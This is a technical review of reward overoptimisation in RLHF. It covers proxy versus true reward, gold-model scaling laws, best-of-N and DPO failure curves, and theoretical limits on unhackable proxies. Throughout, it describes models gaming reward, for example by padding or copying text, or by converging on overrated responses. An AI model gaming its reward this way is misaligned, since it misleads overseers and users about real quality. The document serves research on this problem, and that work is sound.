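# The gap between proxy reward and true reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback: how it is reduced, and where the methods fail

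## How RLHF creates a proxy reward, and how optimisation separates it from the true one

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers and pick the better one, a second network learns to score answers by predicting those picks, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that score well. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games, and by 2019 they were applying it to text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, which OpenAI trained this way, to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

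Designers want good answers, but nobody can measure the quality of an answer directly. That unobserved quality is the true reward, and the measurable score that training maximises in its place is the proxy reward. The two mostly agree on ordinary answers, which is why RLHF helps at all. But training searches for high-scoring answers, and some answers score highly because of errors in the proxy. As optimisation gets stronger, both rewards rise at first, but eventually the true reward falls while the proxy keeps rising. This is called overoptimisation. Reward hacking is the broader term for gaining proxy reward in ways the designers would not endorse, such as padding an answer because longer answers score better.

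### From comparisons to a score

RLHF starts from a pretrained language model, which developers usually fine-tune first on demonstration answers written by people. The resulting model is the reference policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses actions. Here, it is the language model, treated as a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y to a prompt x.

Labellers then compare responses. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and asked them to rank four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses gave 36 pairs. They used rankings rather than marks out of ten because Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had found, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained marks and that comparisons were almost as useful in synthetic tests.

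The reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, r(x, y). The Bradley–Terry formula connects those numbers to the comparisons:

P(labeller prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

If two responses have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. If one response's reward is higher by 1, its chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, its chance is 95%. Fitting adjusts the model's parameters to minimise the average of −log P, where P is the probability the formula gave to the response the labeller chose.

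The formula uses only differences between rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, so developers set the zero point by convention. InstructGPT's developers, for example, shifted the rewards so that the human-written demonstrations averaged zero. The difference between two responses' rewards is the predicted log-odds that a labeller will choose one over the other. If 95% of labellers would pick A over B, a perfectly fitted reward model scores A about 3 higher, even if the 95% are mistaken.

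Reward models are usually tested on how well they predict labellers' choices, and InstructGPT's did about as well as another labeller would. Its training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The reward models predicted the choices of labellers they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of labellers they had never seen with 69.6%. But most of the comparisons were between responses from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning, so the accuracy figures apply to responses like those.

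### The objective and its optimum

The last stage trains a new policy, starting from the reference policy, to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average proxy reward of the policy's responses. The second penalises the policy for moving away from the reference policy. KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over responses that the new policy produces, in nats when the logarithm is natural. The weight λ, which many papers write as β, sets how large the penalty is for a given divergence. OpenAI's researchers maximised this objective with PPO, a standard algorithm that samples responses, scores them and adjusts their probabilities in small steps.

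In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used the penalty to deter the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and to keep its outputs from differing too much from those the reward model was trained on.

The objective has an exact solution. Fix a prompt. Adding a little probability to a response y brings in r(y) and costs λ(log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + 1). At the optimum the net benefit has to be the same for every response, because otherwise moving probability from one to another would still pay. So r(y) − λ log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] is a constant, and rearranging gives

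π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one.

The formula is easier to read as odds. The odds between two responses under the optimal policy are their odds under the reference policy, times the exponential of their proxy reward difference over λ. A response with zero probability under the reference policy therefore stays at zero, but a rare response can become likely. If a response is a thousand times less likely than another under the reference policy, it becomes the more likely of the two once its proxy reward is higher by more than about 6.9λ, which is a small difference when λ is small.

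Real training only approaches this optimum. Ziegler and colleagues compared their trained policies with it and found a significant shortfall after two million samples, which longer training largely closed. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rewrites the same objective so that the policy trains directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a review, describes it as a standard alternative for open-weight models. DPO still optimises a proxy, because its data are a finite set of human choices.

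### Best-of-N

A developer can also optimise against the proxy without further training. Best-of-N draws N responses from the reference policy, scores each with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. With N = 1 this is the same as the reference policy, and a larger N means stronger optimisation.

To put best-of-N on the same scale as training, researchers convert N into a KL divergence:

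KL ≈ log N − (N − 1)/N

The KL divergence between best-of-N sampling and the reference policy can be derived by ranking all possible responses by reward and giving each a position u between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). One draw from the reference policy is uniformly distributed on that interval, and the best of N draws has density N·u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average log of that density over best-of-N's outputs, which is log N + (N − 1)·E[log u], where E[log u] = −1/N.

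Best-of-n sampling gives a KL divergence from the initial policy of about log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 nats for four samples and 5.9 for a thousand. Reinforcement learning can go much further. Stiennon and colleagues pushed one policy to a KL of 250, and by this formula best-of-n would need around e^251 samples to match it.

For years, papers treated the conversion as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is an upper bound on the true KL, because the derivation above assumes that no response is sampled twice. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other, so the true KL can never exceed log 2 (about 0.69), while the formula grows without limit as N increases. If δ is the largest probability the reference policy gives to any single response, the error is at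 most 2N(N − 1)δ. The formula is close to right for long free-form answers, where every exact wording is very improbable, but may be well off for short ones. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same upper bound on the KL by a different method.

### Where the proxy goes wrong

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the proxy gap as true reward minus proxy reward for a given prompt and response. If the gap is the same for every response to a prompt, it is harmless because it cancels in the normalising constant, Z(x). The harm comes from gaps that differ between responses, which make the proxy overrate some responses relative to others. These differences have at least three causes, and fixing one may not fix the others.

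The simplest source of error is too little data, because a reward model is estimated from a finite, noisy sample of human choices. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons and found that doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1%, while doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8%. Those gains are small, but more comparisons of the same kind do reduce this error.

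The reward model is much less reliable on responses unlike its training data. The comparisons cover what the reference policy tends to write, and optimisation, by design, moves the policy towards responses that the reference policy seldom writes. Ziegler and colleagues described this in 2019 as a distributional shift, in which the reward model trains on samples from one policy and then has to score samples from another. Wang and colleagues argue that superficial correlates of quality come to dominate the score where the training data is thin. In the summarisation experiments, a measure's accuracy depended on which model wrote the summaries. ROUGE, a fixed formula that counts word overlap with a reference summary, agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from models without RLHF, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from a model with it. The learned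 reward models agreed with labellers 62% of the time on summaries from the RLHF model, but when the researchers optimised hard enough against an early version, its scores became anti-correlated with human preference.

Finally, the human judgements can themselves be wrong. Even unlimited comparisons covering every kind of response would not fix this, because the reward model would learn the labellers' mistakes more precisely. Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisers that mostly copied whole sentences from the source, apparently because copying was easy for hurried labellers to check. On Reddit posts, the labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, which the researchers took as a sign that the labellers were not judging the quality they had been hired to judge.

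### Three responses, worked through

Training can go wrong even when the proxy reward is right nearly all the time, as the following toy example shows. It is adapted from an appendix to Gans (2026), *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, with the spurious scores simplified from 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 to 0, 0 and 1.

Gans treats the proxy as a mixture of true quality and a spurious feature that earned approval in the preference data without making answers better. Length is a plausible example. Stiennon and colleagues found that when people improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the largest reward model used to score policies scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

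Take one prompt with three possible responses, and let the proxy be 0.6 × quality + 0.4 × spurious score.

| Response | Reference probability | True quality | Spurious score | Proxy reward | Probability at λ = 0.1 | Probability at λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.784 | 0.142 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.130 | 0.00002 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.087 | 0.858 |

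Before any optimisation, average true quality is 0.49 × 0.9 + 0.49 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.743.

With λ = 0.1, the factors exp(r/λ) in the formula for the optimum are e^5.4 ≈ 221.4 for A, e^3.6 ≈ 36.6 for B and e^6.4 ≈ 601.8 for C. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 108.5, 17.9 and 12.0, and dividing each of these by their sum, about 138.5, gives the probabilities in the table. Optimisation has raised average true quality to 0.784 × 0.9 + 0.130 × 0.6 + 0.087 × 0.4 ≈ 0.818, mainly by moving probability from B to A.

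With λ = 0.02, the exponents are 27, 18 and 32. Dividing all three factors by e^27, which doesn't affect the final probabilities, gives 1, e^−9 ≈ 0.0001 and e^5 ≈ 148.4. Multiplying these by the reference probabilities gives 0.49, 0.00006 and 2.968, which sum to 3.458. Response C, the worst of the three, now has 86% of the probability, and average true quality drops to 0.142 × 0.9 + 0.858 × 0.4 ≈ 0.471, while average proxy reward has risen at every step, from 0.454 to 0.525 to 0.626.

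True quality turns downward because C scores 0.1 higher than A. C starts out 24.5 times rarer than A, so it becomes more common only when exp(0.1/λ) exceeds 24.5, which happens once λ falls below about 0.031. At λ = 0.04, before C overtakes A, true quality has already fallen to 0.733, below its starting value.

Best-of-N sampling shows the same pattern. It selects C whenever C is in the batch. Increasing the number of samples from 4 to 100 raises the chance of that from about 8% to 87%, and average quality falls from 0.844 to 0.466.

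Checking the proxy on the reference policy's own responses would have given little warning. Under the reference probabilities, proxy and quality have a covariance of 0.0119 and standard deviations of 0.093 and 0.156 respectively, so their correlation is 0.0119 / (0.093 × 0.156) ≈ 0.82. The proxy correctly ranks 92% of pairs of different responses drawn from the reference policy. Every error involves C, which makes up 2% of the sampled responses.

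The numbers are invented, so they don't show how often responses like C occur with real reward models. Measuring that would require a true-quality column, which nobody has for a real language model.

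## Measuring the gap with a stand-in for the true reward

Researchers could use human judgements to plot true reward against optimisation, but the differences between neighbouring points on the curve are small and labellers disagree, so each point would take a great many comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labellers with a second, larger reward model. They defined its score as the true reward, so they could measure it as often as they liked.

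### The gold-model experiment

The experiment follows the RLHF pipeline, except that a large reward model, called the gold reward model, replaces the human labellers. Researchers take pairs of responses and label as preferred whichever one the gold model scores higher. They train a much smaller reward model on those labels, then optimise a policy against the small model alone. At each stage they score the policy's responses with both models. The small model's score is the proxy reward, and the gold model's score stands in for the true reward.

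Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward model. Their proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They generated 100,000 comparisons, using 90,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. In most runs, the policy had 1.2 billion parameters and was trained without a KL penalty. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and expressed gold rewards in standard deviations.

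Gold reward rose and then fell, both under best-of-N and under reinforcement learning. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they fitted the gold curves with two formulas:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α determines the early gains, and β determines how quickly the proxy's errors reduce them. Under the best-of-N formula, gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β). The gain falls to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL at the peak. Under the reinforcement learning formula, gold reward peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain falls to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL at the peak.

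Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying different curves, so the formulas describe the data without explaining it. They point out that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. They chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it still predicted the gold scores well when they then ran the experiment up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

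Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-N for the same improvement. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to reward, which also increases the KL, so the same KL value isn't comparable between the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

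### What the curves depend on

Larger reward models were less prone to overoptimization. For both methods, β fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For best-of-N, α also changed smoothly with size, while for reinforcement learning a single α fitted every size. These trends let Gao and colleagues predict the peak gold reward for a reward model of a given size.

Increasing the policy from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters made less difference than one might expect. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less, but it peaked at almost the same KL, and its gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same size. The comparison covered only these two sizes.

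Training reward models on more comparisons raised gold scores and reduced overoptimisation, but α and β followed no clear trend as the amount of data grew. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data barely helped. A model that gives both answers equal probability has a loss of log 2, about 0.693. The average loss was 0.686 with 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes over the same 2,000, and 0.655 with 8,000 different ones.

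Gao and colleagues also considered what kind of error could make gold reward fall. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Then each extra point of proxy reward brings, on average, Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)) points of gold reward. If the two variances are equal, gold reward rises by half a point on average for each point of proxy reward. With this kind of error, gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. Since it did fall, the errors must have been of some other kind, and Gao and colleagues mainly attributed the fall to the proxy becoming inaccurate on responses unlike its training data.

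### The same curve without a separate reward model

DPO has no separate reward model, but it can overoptimise too. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, each at seven strengths of the KL constraint. They measured performance by win rate, the share of cases in which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

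For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Under loose constraints, most runs did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then declined. The 1-billion-parameter model got worse almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

Rafailov and colleagues found that Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in √KL, the shape of Gao's best-of-N formula, fitted about as well. Their data confirm that win rates rise and then fall as KL grows, but don't show which formula describes the curve.

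This problem arises because the DPO loss depends only on responses in the dataset. Suppose there are three possible responses, A, B and C, and no labeller has seen C. One labeller prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and the reference policy makes A and B equally likely. The loss is then lowest whenever the trained policy also makes A and B equally likely. The loss is therefore the same for a policy that gives A and B 50% each as for one that gives them 1% each and puts 98% on C.

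The pattern also appears with newer kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a run that trained a model on medical questions with rubric rewards, which score an answer against a list of criteria. On a harder set of health questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the proxy climbed to 72%.

### How much optimisation the data can support

None of this tells a developer how far to optimise with the comparisons they have. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a law for that. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they argue, the attainable gain in true reward grows as

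√min(log M, K)

They derive it from a deliberately simple model. There is a large stock of possible responses, and each has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response admissible with probability p. The M comparisons tell the policy which response in each pair is better. The reference policy knows nothing about rewards and so earns μ on average. A policy that has seen the comparisons earns more, and the extra is its gain, Δ. The theorem puts a ceiling on it:

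Δ ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The ceiling combines two separate bounds, one from the KL budget and one from the data.

For the KL budget, compare the trained policy with the reference policy in the same random world. Only the choice of response differs, so the divergence between the two situations is at most K. A standard inequality says that for any quantity f, its average under one distribution is at most the KL divergence to a second distribution plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the second. Let f be t times the chosen response's reward above μ, where t is any positive number. Under the reference policy the choice has nothing to do with reward, so the reward is an ordinary normal draw and the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

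Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every positive t, and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where the bound becomes σ√(2K). A policy that stays close to the reference policy therefore can't be very selective, however good the information it uses.

For the data, count the responses that the comparisons mention. There are at most 2M of them. The data reveal nothing about any other response, so choosing one of those earns μ on average. Any gain has to come from the responses that appear in the data and suit the prompt, of which there are on average at most 2pM. The policy can do no better than pick the best of these every time. Call the best one's reward above μ Z, and set Z to zero if none beats μ. The exponential of a maximum is no larger than the sum of the exponentials, so the average of exp(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM) · exp(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

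Δ ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

This is the earlier expression with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the same choice of t gives the upper bound σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). The bound holds even if the exact reward of every response in the data is known, so it also holds when the labels are noisy.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can get near this ceiling. Their policy takes about √(2M) responses and compares every pair once, which uses up the M comparisons and ranks the whole set. It then draws a random subset of roughly e^K of the admissible responses and returns the highest-ranked one. When K and the data are both large, the gain approaches σ√(2 · min{K, log(p√(2M))}). Since log √M is half of log M, this falls short of the ceiling by a factor of at most about √2. With noisy labels, ranking the responses by their share of wins works nearly as well once there are enough of them.

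The ceiling suggests that the budget K should grow like log(pM). If K is well below log(pM), some of the information in the data goes unused, and if K is well above it, the data contain nothing more to learn and the extra optimisation can only act on the proxy's errors. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify about 2.3 more nats. For best-of-N, where KL is about log N − 1, this means raising N in proportion to M.

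The theorem limits the gain, so past the right K it implies a plateau at best, not the fall that Gao and colleagues saw. In the proof, the proxy is the best possible estimate of each response's reward given the data, so the expected true reward always equals the expected proxy reward, and optimising the proxy harder is never harmful. The fall in real experiments must come from reward models worse than that ideal.

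### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts, they sampled 600 responses from a 4-billion-parameter reference policy and paired them, which gave 300 comparisons per prompt and 300,000 in all. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, keeping 300 comparisons for each.

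They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and applied best-of-N with N up to 8,192, where the KL divergence is about 8 nats. For each proxy, they found the highest average gold gain at any N, then fitted a + b√log M to these peaks. They repeated this with tilting, which reweights the same 8,192 responses by the exponential of their proxy reward to approximate the optimal policy for a KL penalty. Finally, they replaced the exact labels with noisy ones drawn from the Bradley–Terry formula, which changed 33.6% of the labels. R² is the share of the variation in peak gains that the curve explains.

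| Proxy | Labels | R² of √log M, best-of-N | R² of √log M, tilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | exact | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| 0.6B | noisy | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| 1.7B | exact | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 1.7B | noisy | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| 4B | exact | 0.972 | 0.970 |

The gains clearly do not grow in proportion to M or √M. For the 0.6B proxy with exact labels and best-of-N, fits to M and √M had R² values of only 0.571 and 0.803. Log M is much harder to rule out. In the same condition, its R² was 0.990, against 0.992 for √log M. With noisy labels, log M fitted the 0.6B proxy slightly better than √log M, with R² values of 0.954 against 0.951 for best-of-N and 0.949 against 0.947 for tilting. None of the tests on the 0.6B proxy could distinguish log M from √log M. With exact labels and the two larger proxies, the tests favoured √log M.

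A high R² is also fairly easy to get here, since each fit passes a two-parameter curve through ten points that rise and flatten. The fits concern the height of the peak and don't test whether the best K grows like log M, so the advice to scale K this way rests on the theory.

The experiment also departs from the theory in an important way, because the theory assumes that rewards are independent. Under that assumption, comparing two responses gives no information about a third. If every response appears in only one pair, as in the experiment's data, the best a policy can do is choose a response that won its comparison. The winner of a pair is on average σ/√π, or about 0.56σ, above the mean, regardless of the number of pairs. Real reward models get more out of such data because they learn features that many responses share, and can then score new responses to new prompts. The theory represents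 that learning only through the single number p. Its success in predicting the shape of the curve is encouraging, but the prediction may be correct even if the theory's explanation is wrong.

The assumption of normally distributed rewards seems to matter less. Aouad and colleagues found that gold scores were skewed towards low values for all four of the test prompts they examined, yet the law fitted well.

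### What ten times more data buys

If the gain is proportional to √log M, going from 1,000 comparisons to 10,000 raises the gain by about 15%. Going from 30,000 to 300,000 raises it by 11%, and from 1 million to 10 million by 8%. Doubling the gain requires quadrupling log M, so a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion.

The fitted curves include a constant a, so it is safer to compare the share of the experiment's total improvement that came from each tenfold increase in comparisons. Under √log M, the step from 600 comparisons to 6,000 accounts for 41% of the improvement between 600 and 300,000, and the step from 30,000 to 300,000 accounts for 33%. Under log M, every tenfold step accounts for 37%. These figures are so close that it is no surprise the noisy results didn't show which law fits better. The predictions would differ more at larger scales. Increasing from 300,000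 to 30 million comparisons would add another 59% of the original improvement under √log M and 74% under log M.

Either way, collecting more comparisons of the same kind narrows the gap only slowly. These figures also assume that the developer stops at the best N, which Aouad and colleagues found by looking at the gold scores. A developer with only a proxy can't do that.

### When the stand-in is wrong too

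The gold model is itself a proxy, a reward model trained on human choices, and it makes mistakes. Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models of the same size as Gao and colleagues' gold model, and these predicted labellers' choices only about 70% of the time. The 70-billion-parameter model does better, but *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which describes its training, reports an accuracy of only 73.7% on JudgeBench and 79.9% on RM-Bench, two tests made of pairs in which one response is known to be better.

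Gao and colleagues give an example in which the gold model scored a wrong answer above the right one. The prompt is a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water. With N = 10, best-of-N returned the right answer, a sponge, which got a gold score of 0.48. With N = 30,000, it returned an answer about potholes, which got 0.55, so the change appears as an improvement on the gold curve.

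A flaw in the gold model passes into the labels, and the proxy learns it. When the policy exploits that flaw, both scores go up, so the experiment detects only the proxy's failures to copy the gold model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setting leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. The real gap could therefore be wider than the measured one.

The gold and proxy models can also share flaws that did not come from the labels. Gao and colleagues built both from GPT-3 models, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) finds that reward models take on biases from the language models they are built from. Aouad and colleagues used different model families for gold and proxy, which should help, although *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that models from different families still make many of the same mistakes.

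Another risk is that the stand-in is more consistent than people are. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) ran the whole pipeline with paid human raters and found that win rates rose and then fell as optimisation continued. This is good evidence that overoptimisation is not an artefact of gold models. They saw the same rise and fall with 13 simulated raters, built from language models with different prompts, once they also flipped 25% of the training labels at random. But when a single GPT-4 prompt supplied both the labels and the final judgements, win rates no longer fell. Best-of-1,024 then looked much better than PPO, which contradicted the human results.

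The GPT-4 prompt was about as accurate as a person at matching the human majority, but it was much more consistent. The error rate of a single rating against a majority of ratings from the same source was 0.35 for people and 0.1 for GPT-4. Dubois and colleagues suspect that varied human labels produce worse reward models, which are then easier to exploit. Consistent labels don't always hide the fall, since it also appeared with Gao's gold model, which was perfectly consistent. But a stand-in can match people well on average and still indicate the wrong stopping point. Later work still uses this design. For instance, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a reward model called AlpacaRM as gold.

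Researchers don't need a gold model for tasks where a program can check the answer. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) used such tasks to study best-of-N with learned reward models, covering 65 combinations of task and reward model in mathematics, science, general knowledge, coding and instruction-following. Correctness rarely declined, and only in code generation. In a separate test on mathematics problems, with 256 answers per problem, none of four reward models produced a clear decline when given the question. When Gui and colleagues withheld the question from one of them, correctness on the harder problem set peaked at N = 4 and had dropped by 6 percentage points at N = 256.

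These results suggest that, at modest N, gold-model curves may make overoptimisation look more common than it is. They don't show that it disappears under stronger optimisation. The 65 combinations had only 32 responses per prompt, which is about 2.5 nats. Even 256 responses amount to only 4.5, while Gao and colleagues went to 10 with best-of-N. Correctness is also the easiest part of quality to check, and people want other things from an answer that no program can score.

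## Which proxies are safe to optimise

Experiments with a stand-in for the true reward measure how far a developer can safely optimise one particular reward model. Knowing in advance what makes a proxy safe under any amount of optimisation would be more useful. Theorists have proposed several standards for this, but a learned reward model cannot meet the strict ones, and meeting the weaker ones is not enough to prevent harm.

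### Proxies that can never mislead

The strictest standard comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the average rewards that a policy π earns under two reward functions. The two functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If no such policies exist, the functions are unhackable, and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

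A proxy reward and a true reward never contradict each other if either is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same score, or if the two are equivalent, meaning they rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues proved that these are the only such pairs when the set of policies includes all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random.

Increasing a proxy reward can lower the true reward even when the proxy ranks every answer correctly. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the proxy gives them 1, 0.6 and 0. A policy that always gives the middle answer earns a true reward of 0.5 and a proxy reward of 0.6. A policy that gives the best answer 55% of the time and the worst 45% of the time earns 0.55 on both. Switching from the second policy to the first therefore raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

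The general proof relies on average reward being linear in a policy's probabilities. Given two nontrivial unhackable rewards, we can blend a policy that is best under both with one that is worst under both. As the share of the best policy grows, both rewards rise steadily. For any other policy π, one blend matches its true reward and one matches its proxy reward. If these blends had different shares, a blend between them would beat π on one reward and lose to it on the other, which cannot happen if the rewards are unhackable. The two shares must therefore be equal for every policy, so the two rewards order all policies identically.

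For a language model, this means the proxy must equal the true reward times a positive constant, plus an offset that may differ between prompts. No reward model fitted to a finite set of noisy comparisons will meet this condition.

Restricting the set of policies helps only if the restriction is severe. Skalse and colleagues tried keeping only the policies within some margin of the best score and, separately, only the policies that nearly always take the same action in a given situation. Neither restriction changes the result, because each set still contains some policy along with every small adjustment to it. With a finite set of policies, however, every reward forms an unhackable pair with some other reward that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. One can find this second reward by gradually changing the first until two policies tie, just before their order would reverse. The pair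 is unhackable because a tie does not contradict the original order.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has eight policies, one for each choice of which of three rooms to clean. The true reward is 1 per clean room. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable because it gives more reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms. Even the two-room proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 on both rewards, while cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic half the time earns 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward.

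The theorem also covers best-of-N with a cap on N, since this involves only finitely many policies. But it guarantees only that some unhackable proxy exists for those policies, and a learned reward model may not be one.

Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict. A proxy is hackable under it even if the only conflict involves a policy that training would never find, and the definition ignores how much true reward is at stake. In the three-answer example above, fully optimising the proxy gives the best answer every time, so a hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked. Skalse and colleagues still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and recommend validating the resulting policy before deploying it.

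### Leaving something out

A designer might settle for a proxy that measures only some of what matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies when this backfires. In its model, people value several attributes of the world, but the proxy depends on only some of them, and a shared constraint prevents all the attributes from rising together.

If optimisation converges, every attribute that the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible value. If one were above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes.

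Their example is a content recommender with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose that these two start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total utility of 16, and that the system shifts resources evenly from the second pair to the first. Utility first rises, reaching 20, the most the constraint allows, when all four attributes are at 5. The proxy keeps rising until revenue and engagement quality are each about 7.07 and the other two are zero. Utility is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

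In this example the damage has a limit, because pushing an attribute below zero frees no resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers cases without such a limit. For any level of utility, however low, optimising the proxy eventually takes utility below that level if an omitted attribute has a low enough minimum. The theorem requires that, for every level of utility, the feasible states with at least that much utility form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, a large enough change to the world in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable.

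The same model gives a condition under which an incomplete proxy is safe for a while. An attribute's sensitivity is the utility it adds per unit of the constraint it uses up. If the proxy includes the most sensitive attributes and the optimiser wastes nothing, small improvements in the proxy also raise utility. In the recommender example, revenue and engagement quality are the more sensitive pair until all four attributes reach 5, the point at which utility starts to fall.

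Reward models usually give some weight to most of what labellers care about. In the recommender example, if the proxy gave diversity and well-being just one-seventh of their proper weight, full optimisation would leave utility no lower than at the start. With half their proper weight, utility would end at about 19.0. The theorem therefore applies best to qualities that labellers cannot see at all.

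### Small average errors

In the earlier three-response example, optimisation converged on an overrated response that made up 2% of the reference policy's output. A far rarer overrated response can do just as much harm, even when the reward model's average error is tiny.

Suppose half of the reference policy's answers are good, with a true reward of 1, and the rest are poor, with a true reward of 0. The reward model scores every answer correctly except one poor answer, which it scores as 2. The reference policy writes that answer once in a million samples, so the average error is 0.000002, and a test on 10,000 new samples has only about a 1% chance of including it. Yet the policy that maximises the proxy always writes that answer, so its true reward is 0, compared with 0.5 for the reference policy. A KL penalty doesn't always prevent this. When the penalty's weight λ is below about 0.076,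 the optimal policy writes the overrated answer more often than all the good answers combined.

A low average error does offer some protection if the trained policy stays close to the reference policy. Let ε be the average absolute error on the reference policy's responses. If the trained policy makes no response more than w times as likely as the reference policy does, its average error is at most wε. In the example, w is a million, so the bound is 2, which is the actual error. To protect against every possible policy, ε would have to be small compared with the probability of the rarest response. A 200-token answer whose tokens each had a 50% chance has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰, so no realistic amount of testing could establish an error that small.

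Whether a proxy is safe to optimise also depends on how the developer uses the reward model. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Zhu and others, who showed that a policy trained on a reward model fitted in the ordinary way can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, provided the data cover the relevant responses well enough.

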